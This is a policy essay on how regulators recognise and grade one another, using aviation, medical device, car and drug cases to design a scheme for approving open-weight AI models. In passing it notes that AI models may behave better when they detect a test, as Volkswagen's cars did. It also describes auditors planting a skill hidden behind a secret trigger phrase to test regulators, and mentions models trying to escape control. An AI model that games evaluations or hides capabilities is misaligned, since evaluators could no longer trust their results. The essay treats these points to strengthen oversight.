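EASA spent more than 20 months reviewing the MAX before it let the aircraft return. It asked Boeing and the FAA for information but drew its own conclusions, and soon extended its review from MCAS to the whole flight control system. It found that damage to a single bundle of wires could move the tail without a command from the pilots, a risk the original certification should have eliminated. Its simulator tests also showed that one emergency procedure gave the crew far too much to do. Boeing had to separate the wires, and EASA had the procedure rewritten.

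Canada's own review took about 15,000 hours, according to World of Aviation. Officials told the parliamentary committee that certifying the Airbus A220 from scratch had taken about 160,000. The two projects differed in many ways, but a serious second review may take roughly a tenth as many hours as a full certification. Canada also required an additional cockpit procedure and extra training, according to Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements* (2021).

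Both authorities then became more cautious about American aircraft. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that his agency had been becoming less involved in projects the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend," he said, promising more independent review (AIN, 2021). The change also applied to aircraft from Canada and Brazil, according to Infobae's *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max signoff nears* (2021), although neither country had issued the MAX's original certification. The FAA told members of Congress that it was monitoring EASA's reviews to ensure they stayed consistent with the US-EU agreement (AIN, *Dickson*, 2021).

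A Canadian official, David Turnbull, said that the 2018 plan with the United States was being rewritten (WIXX). He worried that under full acceptance Canada would "lose the ability to calibrate" its decisions to other authorities' behavior. But Canada did not propose to certify every foreign aircraft from scratch, and witnesses from its aerospace industry warned that leaving the recognition system would hurt Canadian exports. Europe has since resumed reducing its second reviews, starting with small aircraft of familiar design.

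The FAA's problems outlasted the grounding. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and that October DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective. The Senate Commerce Committee has pointed to continued reports of pressure on the Boeing employees who act for the agency. A partner regulator that restored full trust in 2021 because the FAA promised reforms would have done so too early.

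### PIP breast implants

In the EU, the maker of a medical device hires a private certifier, known as a notified body, and approval from one certifier lets the maker sell the device throughout the EU. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany to certify its breast implants. From about 2001, PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for use in the body. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived.

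French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. The United States, which did not accept European certificates, had fared better. FDA inspectors visited PIP's factory in 2000 and found serious faults in how it made a different, saline-filled implant. The FDA sent PIP a public warning letter, but the company kept selling in Europe for another ten years.

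It is hard to prove that fees made the auditors lenient, since PIP deceived them and European law did not then require surprise visits. But a certifier that relied on manufacturers for its income might lose customers by being stricter, so it had little reason to do more than the law required. AI auditors would be in the same position if developers chose and paid them.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

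Car makers in the EU apply to a national authority, whose approval is valid in every member state. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that cleaned the exhaust properly only when it detected a laboratory test. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. European authorities, mostly Germany's, had approved the cars sold in Europe. Researchers from West Virginia measured the excess on ordinary roads in 2013 and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015 under pressure from American and Californian regulators.

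The European Commission's scientists had found several years earlier that diesel cars were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, yet national authorities did not look for illegal software. Some may not have known how. They also had reason not to try, because car makers are large employers and pay for the approval tests.

In the next dispute, in 2016, German officials accused Fiat of using similar software in cars that Italy had approved. Italy rejected the accusation, and Germany could do little except complain to the European Commission, because only Italy could withdraw the approval. Germany had an interest in finding fault with Fiat, which competed with its own car makers, and Italy had an interest in defending it. Any AI scheme would face similar mixed motives when a member objected to one of another member's leading companies.

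Some AI models also behave better when they recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Repeating the laboratory test in ten countries would have produced a clean result each time. The American researchers succeeded because they tested the cars differently.

### Contaminated cough syrups from India

In October 2022 WHO issued an alert about four cough and cold syrups that an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, had exported to The Gambia. Laboratory tests found unacceptable amounts of diethylene glycol, which had killed Americans in 1937, and the related ethylene glycol. About 70 Gambian children died of kidney failure. A few months later, syrup from another Indian company was linked to dozens of deaths in Uzbekistan. Maiden denied wrongdoing, and the Indian government said its own tests of retained samples had found no contamination.

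India had licensed the factory, but the syrups were for export only. The Indian government said that importing countries normally test such products themselves. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test them. Each country could assume the other was responsible for testing, and neither did it. A recognition agreement would need to specify who performs each test, especially when a member approves a product that its own citizens will not use.

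India responded in June 2023 by requiring a government-approved laboratory to test cough syrups before export. The rule did not cover syrups sold within India, where a contaminated one killed more than 20 children in autumn 2025. WHO again warned other countries and drew attention to the gap in domestic testing.

### Exemptions by lawmakers

Sometimes a regulator has the skill and independence to refuse a product, but the legislature relaxes the law. After the MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA not to certify new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the MAX lacked such a system and were going to miss the deadline. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same cockpit. Congress exempted the two versions that December, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX family.

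The compromise may have been reasonable, but lawmakers made it, and a foreign authority that trusted the FAA's engineers had no particular reason to trust Congress. The American testing framework, as first presented, exempted open-weight models, which raises the same difficulty. Exemptions are usually public, so partners can exclude exempt products from recognition. They can't do this when a regulator's staff have missed something without anyone knowing.

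### Do companies look for lenient regulators?

Forum shopping means choosing the regulator most likely to approve a product. Mutual recognition makes this more attractive because a company that expects strict regulators to refuse its product needs approval from only one other. Regulators may also compete for applicants if applications bring in fees or jobs.

The best evidence that competition makes reviewers lenient, and that applicants seek out lenient reviewers, comes from private inspectors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at a higher rate, and drivers whose cars had failed were more likely to use a different garage next time. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same flaws as one that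 had been recalled, and found European certifiers willing to consider approving it.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution.

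Evidence about governments is weaker. A company may choose a regulator because it is quick, has the right experts or works in a familiar language. Forum shopping also can't explain most of the failures above. Boeing designs its aircraft in America, so it had to go to the FAA. Volkswagen relied largely on its home authority, and PIP's German certifier was large and well known. Checking only for companies that apply in unlikely places would have missed all three cases.

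Open-weight developers could choose a lenient regulator more easily than any of these companies. Boeing would have to move its design work abroad to get a different lead regulator, but an AI company could set up a small subsidiary in a lenient country and publish the weights from there. The scheme could prevent this by assigning each application to the country where the developer has most of its staff and computers. It could also assign evaluators at random, as in Gujarat.

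### When large markets raise standards

Competition between regulators can raise standards as well as lower them. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other places, because manufacturers wanted to sell in California and found it cheaper to make cleaner cars for everyone. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford argues that EU rules often spread the same way. This works best when the market is too large to abandon and the company can't easily make a separate version of its product for it.

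Volkswagen's fraud came to light because the company wanted to sell cars in America and so had to answer to American regulators. Foreign regulators also made stricter demands in the MAX case. EASA wanted an additional software check on the sensors that had failed in both crashes. Fortune (2020) reported that EASA's views carried unusual weight because the affair had damaged the FAA's reputation. Boeing agreed to build the check into the largest MAX and add it to the MAX planes already flying, so passengers outside Europe would benefit too. Canada pushed for simulator training, and Boeing dropped its opposition in early 2020.

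Open weights meet one of Bradford's conditions very well, since a developer normally publishes the same file for everyone. If a strict regulator persuaded the developer to remove a dangerous ability before release, the whole world would get the safer model. The other condition, that the company needs the strict regulator's market, is harder to meet. Boeing could not afford to lose European airlines as customers, but a developer that gives its weights away may earn little in Europe. Strict countries would have more influence over companies that also sell hosted models in their markets.

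### Repairs after failure

After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU required certifiers to make surprise visits, and teams from the Commission and several member states began to inspect the certifiers. Some certifiers lost their authority or gave up the work. A 2017 regulation gave these changes a stronger legal basis.

The EU reformed its rules in 2018 after the Volkswagen scandal. National authorities must now test at least one car already on sale for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. A country can also act against an unlawful car on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it, which Germany could not do in the Fiat dispute.

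The table shows how far each repair would help with an open-weight model.

| Repair | Where governments used it | Effect once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Independent recheck | 737 MAX | Can reveal a danger, but can't remove the model |
| Emergency ban by any country | 737 MAX | Stops hosted services and law-abiding businesses, but not private copies |
| Surprise visits and joint inspection of certifiers | PIP | Improves later approvals only |
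| Testing of products already on sale | Volkswagen | Works well as a test, because anyone can download the model |
| Fines | Volkswagen | May deter the developer next time, if it has assets within reach |
| Recall | PIP, Volkswagen and cough syrups | Does not work |
| Test before export | Cough syrups | Too late; works only before publication |
| International alert | Cough syrups | Helps hospitals, banks and software companies to prepare |

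Testing after release might show within days that the approving regulator had been careless. Knowing this would be useful before the next application, but the car authorities also expect their tests to get faulty cars fixed.

The second review of an open-weight model has to happen before publication, so the receiving regulator would know little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. The 737 MAX flew for 17 months before its first crash, and EASA examined the whole flight control system only after the second. An AI regulator would have to examine a model that closely before anything had gone wrong, even though a trusted partner had already approved it.

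## How do regulators grade one another, and would downgrades work for AI?

A mutual recognition scheme can limit the damage from a weak member by grading each regulator and accepting fewer approvals from those with low grades. Aviation has had such grades since the 1990s, and they have led many governments to improve their oversight. But auditors may arrive years after a regulator's standards have slipped, and governments can use certificates as leverage in trade disputes. Grades could also work for AI regulators, although a downgrade would do nothing about the open-weight models a regulator had already approved.

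### ICAO's audits

ICAO audits how well its member states oversee aviation. ICAO's *Overview of the USOAP* lists eight "critical elements" that the auditors look for, such as adequate laws, qualified inspectors and a way to get safety problems fixed. They check these in eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness, accident investigation and airports. The auditors work largely through standard questions. Mexico answered 790 of them about itself before a recent audit, and later sent ICAO a plan to correct its failures.

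ICAO publishes the share of questions each state satisfies. If the auditors find an immediate danger that the state isn't dealing with, ICAO can also announce a "significant safety concern", which the industry calls a red flag. ICAO cannot stop the state's airlines from flying, but other governments read the results and decide whether to let those airlines in.

ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, from its 2021 work plan, found that the programme was well designed and that staff ran it effectively. But states can postpone an audit they expect to fail. ICAO postponed ten audits and similar activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024, although it had tried to discourage this.

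### The FAA's two categories

The FAA has to decide which foreign airlines may fly to the United States, so it grades their regulators itself. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the agency assesses countries, not individual airlines, and applies ICAO's standards instead of American ones. A small team of inspectors and a lawyer usually spends about a week with the foreign regulator, working through a checklist based on the same eight elements.

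A country that meets the standards for all eight elements gets Category 1. Its airlines may start new routes to the United States and enter codeshares, in which an American airline sells seats on their flights under its own flight number. A country that fails any element gets Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing services to the United States, but none of them can add new ones.

The country can correct the problems before the grade becomes final. The FAA holds "final discussions" with the regulator and records whether each finding is still open. After a downgrade, the country must pass a new assessment to return to Category 1.

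The FAA used to sort countries into three categories, with a middle one for those whose oversight was conditionally acceptable. It merged the lower two in 2000. A regulator with good inspectors and outdated manuals can now get the same grade as one that barely inspects anything, so a foreign government can learn little from the grade about what is wrong.

### The EU's list of banned airlines

The EU bans airlines instead of grading countries, though it can ban every airline from a country whose regulator it doesn't trust. The European Commission decides on bans with advice from the member states' aviation experts, who normally meet two or three times a year. A special procedure covers emergencies.

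The experts agreed unanimously on the latest changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Since the June update, the EU has banned 154 airlines, 126 of them because regulators in 16 countries oversee them inadequately. These airlines can't fly to, from or over the EU, so the ban is much harsher than Category 2. It also affects customers elsewhere. Only 8% of Europeans said they would book a flight with a listed airline, although just half knew the list existed.

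The June update took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list after almost 20 years. The Kyrgyz regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven (ch-aviation, 2026). Reducing the number of airlines is a sensible way for a weak regulator to improve its grade, because it can supervise seven better than twelve. An AI regulator with few testers could similarly agree to assess only a few models a year.

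### WHO's maturity levels and listed authorities

WHO grades medicines regulators on four maturity levels. At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2 it performs part of the essential work. A level 3 regulator is stable and works well, while a level 4 regulator performs at an advanced level and keeps improving. Each regulator first assesses itself against more than 250 indicators. WHO and outside experts then check the answers and agree with the regulator on a plan to close the gaps.

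Level 3 matters most in practice. A vaccine maker can seek WHO prequalification only if its home regulator has reached that level for vaccines. UN agencies look for prequalification when they buy vaccines, so the regulator's grade can determine whether a factory gets large international orders.

WHO also keeps a list of authorities that other regulators can trust. It used to call the trusted group "stringent regulatory authorities", and countries qualified mainly through their ties to ICH. Under a framework introduced in 2022, a regulator must instead reach at least level 3 and then pass an evaluation of its actual work. South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland were the first to qualify, in October 2023. Each listing covers specific products and functions, so a regulator could be listed for inspecting factories but not for approving drugs.

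A small regulator can learn from a listing whose assessment reports are worth using. Britain's MHRA makes roughly the same judgment for itself when it chooses its trusted regulators. A listing doesn't oblige any country to accept the listed regulator's decisions.

### Downgrades in Mexico, Thailand and Costa Rica

The FAA reassessed Mexico's regulator between October 2020 and February 2021 and found that it fell short of ICAO's standards in several areas. The agency moved Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. In *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), it also promised to scrutinize Mexican flights more closely and offered experts to help the regulator improve.

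The FAA's downgrade of Mexico's safety rating prevented Mexican airlines for 28 months from adding American routes, flying existing ones more often or switching to larger aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Restores Mexico’s Safety Rating, Enabling Transborder Expansion For Mexican Airlines*. American airlines could still expand. Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) reported that the three main Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in the first half of 2023. The pandemic disrupted travel in the same period, so the downgrade may not explain all of the fall.

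An interim review in 2022 went badly. A specialist told the newspaper Reforma that the regulator could not show that its inspectors had completed adequate training, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. The FAA sent experts several more times and restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023. The Mexican government said it expected about 50 new routes.

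Thailand took far longer to regain its rating. ICAO gave it a red flag in June 2015, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The FAA downgraded Thailand that December. The Thai government set up a new regulator and made its international airlines reapply for their certificates, and ICAO lifted the red flag in 2017. But Thailand did not regain Category 1 until April 2025. The American downgrade had little immediate effect on Thai Airways, the country's largest airline, because it had dropped its last American route two months before. This may have made fixing the remaining problems less urgent.

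Costa Rica recovered its grade more quickly. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the country had held Category 1 since 1996 when the FAA reassessed it in October 2018, and that it lost the grade in May 2019. It regained Category 1 after further reassessments in 2020 and a meeting in January 2021.

### Do the grades make flying safer?

The FAA's first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators it examined. By 2022, 90% of graded countries were in Category 1, and the FAA presented this as broad evidence that the programme works (Federal Register, 2022).

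The improvement is probably real, but it is in compliance as the FAA measures it. The set of graded countries has also changed, because the FAA removes those that no longer have air links with the United States. Flying became much safer worldwide in the same period, partly because of better aircraft and training, so it is hard to tell how much the grades contributed. Fatal crashes are so rare that a country can have a poor regulator for ten years without one. A good grade for a country's general oversight is also weak evidence that any particular certificate is sound, as the 737 MAX showed.

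The grades change what governments do. In October 2026, Mexico's regulator announced that the FAA had made 21 new findings against it. Within a week, the transport minister had promised the regulator a much larger budget and 100 more operational staff, according to airliners.de's *FAA-Herabstufung* (2026). The FAA had not yet downgraded Mexico, but the threat was enough because Mexico's airlines had a lot to lose.

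### Grades that come too late

Those 21 findings also show how slowly grades change when a regulator declines. The Mexican regulator's funding had fallen by 37% since the FAA restored Category 1, according to an article reproduced in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *MEXICO’s FAA is in trouble again* (2026). The regulator says it needs at least 2 billion pesos a year. It spent 902 million on regaining the grade in 2023 and has received less since, so it has too few trained staff to inspect every airline fully.

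The FAA began its new assessment only in August 2026, almost three years after it restored Mexico's top grade. It asked 339 questions, and *La aviación mexicana recibe informe de la FAA con 21 observaciones* (Quadratín México, 2026) reports that most of the problems concern outdated rules and manuals, training, inspections and staffing. FAA auditors will return on 16 December, and the result should follow in February 2027. Mexico will have kept the top grade throughout. In *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (El Financiero, 2026), officials admit that the same failings have recurred for 15 years, through both the 2021 downgrade and the recovery from it.

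The FAA knows about this weakness. It concluded in 2022 that a grade becomes unreliable after two years unless the FAA is in regular contact with the country over flights or technical help. It also announced that as soon as it told a country it had safety concerns and planned a reassessment, it would freeze that country's flights at current levels and stop accepting its certificates under bilateral agreements. This would have protected passengers during the months of discussion, but also penalised a country before anyone had established that its oversight was poor. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) suspended the policy that August, after governments and others raised questions, and returned to the 2013 rules.

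### The 2026 aircraft dispute

On 29 January 2026 President Trump said he was "decertifying" all Canadian-built aircraft because Canada had not certified several jets made by Gulfstream, an American company. He had no direct legal mandate to do this, according to ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft*. An aircraft certificate is a finding about safety, and Trump did not identify any fault in the aircraft.

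In August, days after trade talks collapsed, Trump wrote that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream jets for ten years "until I got involved", which suggests that Canada had approved at least some by then. He accused Canada of protecting Bombardier, a Montreal company that competes with Gulfstream. ABC News' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier, which has an extensive US footprint* (2026) reported that in September he threatened to ban sales of Bombardier aircraft unless the company built them in the United States. By then, certification had become a minor part of the dispute.

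The threats would have been expensive to carry out. Trevithick (2026) points out in *Trump Threatens Canadian Jets At The Center Of Army Aerial Surveillance Plans* that American regional airlines fly hundreds of Canadian-built jets and that the US Army plans to use Bombardier aircraft for surveillance. But a threat can work without being carried out. If Canadian officials approved a jet sooner because of these threats, a trade dispute would have influenced a safety review.

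The American complaint is also hard for outsiders to judge. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told the Canadian Press that Canada's rigorous certification process explained the delays. BNN Bloomberg's *Fact check* (2026), which carries his comments, calls Trump's claim misleading. Gradek is probably right, since Canada had good reason to be careful after the 737 MAX. Still, a regulator trying to protect Bombardier could have caused the same delay and given the same explanation. Deadlines and written reasons, like those the FAA and EASA must give each other, make it easier to tell caution from protectionism.

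Mexico has reason to be suspicious too. In October 2025, ten months before the FAA's auditors arrived, the US transport secretary blocked 13 routes from Mexico in a dispute over airport access. The Mexican regulator's shrinking budget was reason enough for an audit. But a downgrade would again help American airlines, and the FAA, which decides on downgrades, is part of the department that blocked the routes.

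An AI scheme would be at least as vulnerable to abuse, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers and each would like to keep the other's models out of its markets. Abuse would be harder if experts from many countries had to advise on each grade, as they do before the EU bans an airline. No country should be the sole auditor of its main competitor's regulator. Auditors should publish their findings before anyone discusses penalties, so other members can see whether the evidence supports the grade.

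### An illustrative scheme for AI regulators

The grades below are illustrative. No government has proposed them, and a real scheme would need trials before anyone could set exact thresholds. The grades rest on five criteria.

- **Model access.** The regulator needs the weights of a candidate model several weeks before release, preferably under a legal right and not as a favour from the developer.
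- **Staff and computing power.** It needs people who can test for hacking, biological and other dangers, and enough chips to retrain models as large as Kimi K3.
- **Independence from developers.** Developers should not choose the testers, pay them directly or edit their reports. Testers should not hold shares in a company whose model they assess.
- **Ability to test altered models.** The regulator must be able to remove safeguards, train the model on harmful material and connect it to good tools.
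- **Record of missed dangers.** Auditors should compare the regulator's past findings with what other testers and users later discovered.

| Grade | What the regulator must show | What other members may do with its work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competent testing of models that are already public, and open accounts of its funding | Read its reports, and check any danger it finds |
| 2 | Early access to most candidate models, and independence from developers | Accept its test data, but interpret the data themselves |
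| 3 | Proven skill at testing altered models, with enough staff and chips to do it on time | Rely on its findings, and review only what is new or unusual |
| 4 | A legal right to early access, and at least two years at grade 3 without a serious danger that it missed through carelessness | Let it lead the assessment, and reopen its findings only for reasons on an agreed list |

As in the FAA's programme, a regulator that failed one criterion would be held at the lower grade, even if it was otherwise strong, because the criteria depend on one another. For example, an institute with excellent testers still can't find a danger in a model it hasn't received.

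The British institute might earn grade 3 for its skill, but it could not reach grade 4 because it has no legal right to see any model. If developers withheld enough models, it would fall to grade 1. In September 2026 the White House briefly asked American developers to withhold models from the institute. One government could therefore lower another's grade by keeping models from the other's testers. The scheme would need an exception under which the government that obstructed access would lose a grade and the institute would keep its own.

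Auditors would also find a regulator's record of missed dangers hard to use. A regulator that has assessed only three models may have a clean record by luck, and one that fears a downgrade may hide its mistakes. The auditors could count a missed danger less heavily if the regulator reported it promptly.

Auditors could also set blind tests. Researchers can train a model to hide a skill unless the user types a secret phrase. The auditors could use this method on an open-weight model that is good at hacking, then give it to a regulator for three weeks without saying what was hidden. A team that only asked the model questions would probably find nothing, while a team that retrained it might recover the skill. The test isn't perfect, because a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to recover than one nobody has yet drawn out of an ordinary model. But it would show whether the testers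 could do the work, and the auditors could easily repeat it every few months.

### What a downgrade leaves in circulation

Suppose Canada's regulator has grade 3 and approves five open-weight models in two years. Auditors then discover that it never tried to retrain any of them, and its grade falls to 2. Other members stop relying on its findings and interpret the test data on the sixth Canadian model themselves, but people around the world still have copies of the first five.

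A Category 2 grade also lets existing flights continue, but the FAA can inspect Mexican aircraft more often when they land and ground any that are unsafe. The EU can close its airspace to an airline the day after losing confidence in the airline's regulator. Members of an AI scheme could retest the five models, starting with the most capable, and publish warnings, but they couldn't take the models away from a criminal.

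Delays that are acceptable in aviation would therefore be much more damaging for open weights. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in November. At that pace, a single developer would publish about nine models in the three years between Mexico's restoration and its next assessment. An AI scheme should be able to act between scheduled audits. It could, for example, automatically suspend a regulator's grade when the regulator loses a fifth of its budget or half of its senior testers. Mexico's budget cuts were apparent long before the FAA's auditors came, so a rule like this would have flagged the problem earlier.

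A downgrade also has to hurt somebody's business to be effective. Mexico acted quickly because its airlines want American passengers. A developer that sells hosted models abroad would press its government to keep a good grade, since a bad one would mean slower approvals in other countries. A developer that gives its weights away and earns its money at home might not care.

### Probation, second reviews and separate grades

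Probation would help with regulators that improve for the audit and then relapse. The leader of a Mexican pilots' union says the FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on conditions that included a larger budget. But JDA points out that the FAA's system has no conditional Category 1, so the FAA could not easily act when the budget shrank. An AI regulator that gained or regained a grade could hold it provisionally for two years. Auditors would set a blind test every three months, and the regulator would drop a grade if it failed two in a row or broke its promises on funding. This would inconvenience good regulators, though two years is short compared with the five that Jordan's drug regulator spent joining PIC/S.

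New members also need someone to check their early decisions before a release, because a mistaken approval can't be corrected afterwards. For a new member's first five approvals, the scheme could choose an experienced regulator at random to repeat the most important tests on the same weights. If the two regulators disagreed, the developer would have to wait while they found out why. The FDA checked each EU inspectorate before relying on it, but it could do this at its own pace. AI developers would complain about every week of delay, and the few regulators able to do the second reviews would soon have more than they could handle. New members could pay for these reviews, perhaps with help from a common fund so that poorer countries could still join.

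Separate grades for each type of danger would make better use of regulators that are strong in only one field. WHO already does something similar for drugs. In October 2024 it found that India's regulatory system for vaccines had reached level 3, and a year later a contaminated cough syrup killed more than 20 Indian children. The grade covered only vaccines, but a foreign buyer who had heard only that India was at level 3 might have trusted the syrup too.

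An AI institute might have grade 3 for hacking and grade 1 for biology. Other members could rely on its hacking tests and get biology tests done elsewhere. This would suit small countries, which could build one good team instead of several poor ones. However, a developer publishes all of a model's abilities in one file, so somebody would have to check that a competent regulator had covered every danger before release. Some dangers would have no competent regulator. For example, testers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so no regulator could yet earn more than grade 1 for that danger, and each member would have to judge it for itself.

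## Should one approval be enough, or should any member be able to block a release?

Neither rule works well in a scheme with many members. If any one of ten fairly careful regulators can approve a release, about 40% of dangerous models will get through. If any one of them can block a release, they will hold back about 65% of safe models. Requiring several approvals greatly reduces both errors, unless the regulators tend to make the same mistakes. The best rule also depends on how much harm a mistaken release could do and whether testers can measure the danger in advance.

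### The unilateralist's curse

Under a single-approval rule, a release may go ahead once any one member approves it. If nine of ten regulators refuse a model because it is too good at designing viruses, but the tenth underestimates the danger and approves it, the developer can still publish the weights.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem, which arises when several people can each take an action that affects all of them. If the action is harmful, those who judge it correctly hold back, but the person who most overestimates its value goes ahead, even if nobody is selfish or biased. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants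 ruined large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people can act. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful by about as much as a typical error, one person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people deciding independently, at least one would do so about 50% of the time.

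Governments can't solve this by respecting one another's laws, because the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. Companies have the same problem even without a mutual recognition scheme. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can release, after very little evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

A veto rule, which allows a release only if no member objects, creates the opposite problem. The regulator that most overestimates the danger decides for everyone, even if the other nine are right that the model is safe.

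### How often each rule fails

Let p be the probability that each regulator approves a dangerous model, and q the probability that it refuses a safe one. If n regulators decide independently, they all refuse a dangerous model with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Under a single-approval rule, a dangerous model is approved with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Similarly, a veto rule blocks a safe model with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

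Suppose ten regulators each independently approve 5% of dangerous models and refuse 10% of safe ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI regulators. If one approval is enough, about 40% of dangerous models will be released, because all ten regulators will refuse only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰). If any member can block a release, about 65% of safe models will be blocked, because all ten will approve only about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰). The single-approval rule would almost never block a safe model, and the veto rule would almost never release a dangerous one, because either error would require all ten regulators to make the same mistake.

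Requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the chance that a dangerous model passes from 40.1% to 8.6%, because exactly one regulator approves it in 31.5% of cases. If the scheme required five approvals, a dangerous model would pass about once in 16,000 applications, and the regulators would block a safe one about once in 7,000. Requiring five seems to solve the problem only because the ten regulators here are equally careful and never share a mistake.

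### A lenient member and a persistent developer

Now suppose that nine careful regulators each approve only 2% of dangerous models. If one approval is enough, about 17% of dangerous models would get through. Adding a tenth member that approves half of all dangerous models raises the figure to 58%, and the care of the other nine makes little difference. Requiring two approvals limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Under that rule, the nine alone would let through 1.3% of dangerous models, and the lenient member raises this to 9% because it supplies one of the two approvals half the time.

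These calculations assume that the developer may apply to every regulator. If the scheme instead sent each model to one randomly chosen regulator and treated its decision as final, only 6.8% of dangerous models would pass, even with the lenient member included. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person in a group may decide. The tallest person is no wiser than the others, but the rule stops the most optimistic person from deciding every case.

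A right to keep applying also wastes testers' time. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse organisations in which a rejected project goes to the next reviewer until somebody accepts it. With the original error rates of 5% and 10%, a safe model would go through an average of 1.1 reviews and a dangerous one through eight. Regulators would spend much of their effort on models their partners had already refused. At the very least, a developer should have to disclose earlier refusals of the same weights.

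Developers who know which regulator is friendly may not need to apply to them all. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole find that sponsors of more attractive proposals choose friendlier certifiers. If this also holds for AI, developers of the models people most want would have the least reason to seek a strict regulator's endorsement.

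Each regulator could instead allow for the curse by raising its own standard. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in a group of two, each member should act only if it estimates the benefit to be more than about half the size of a typical error. In a group of four, the estimated benefit should be more than a full typical error. This would help if every regulator did it, but a lenient regulator is the least likely to raise its standard.

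### Shared mistakes

Regulators that use the same test may all miss the same danger. Suppose half of each regulator's 5% error rate comes from a weakness in a common test, and the remaining errors are independent. All ten regulators will then approve one dangerous model in 40 because of that weakness. The table compares this case with fully independent errors. Its last column assumes that wrongful refusals are independent.

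| Approvals required, out of ten | Dangerous models that pass, independent errors | Dangerous models that pass, half of errors shared | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single-approval rule) | 40% | 25% | Almost none |
| 2 | 8.6% | 5% | Almost none |
| 3 | 1.2% | 2.7% | Almost none |
| 5 | Less than 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| 8 | Almost none | 2.5% | 7% |
| 10 (veto rule) | Almost none | 2.5% | 65% |

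When regulators make the same mistakes, the single-approval rule looks better, because their errors overlap instead of adding up. But strict rules become much less effective. Requiring ten approvals instead of three hardly reduces false approvals, and it blocks most of the safe models.

*SoK* (2026), a paper on economic systems for AI agents, gives the effective size of a committee of n members as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between members' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. In the example, ρ is just under 0.5, so ten regulators average out their mistakes about as well as two independent ones.

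There is good evidence that AI graders share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. So if ten institutes all graded their tests with the best available AI, they might miss the same problems.

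In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 language models to accept or reject items such as computer programs and factual claims. Asking the same model several times was almost useless, since it nearly always repeated its mistakes. Panels of different models did better, but their members still shared many errors. Human testers probably share fewer, though they read the same papers and learn many of the same methods.

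Unanimous approval can even be a bad sign. Li and Hai show that this may happen when judges' errors are more alike on bad cases than on good ones. In the example above, a dangerous model that passes the common test gets all ten approvals, while a safe model often gets only eight or nine because one or two members are too cautious.

Harmonised tests let countries compare results, but they also make every country likely to miss the same problems. Two approvals based on different methods may be worth more than five based on the same one, so each institute should run some tests of its own that the others haven't seen.

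### The case for a single approval

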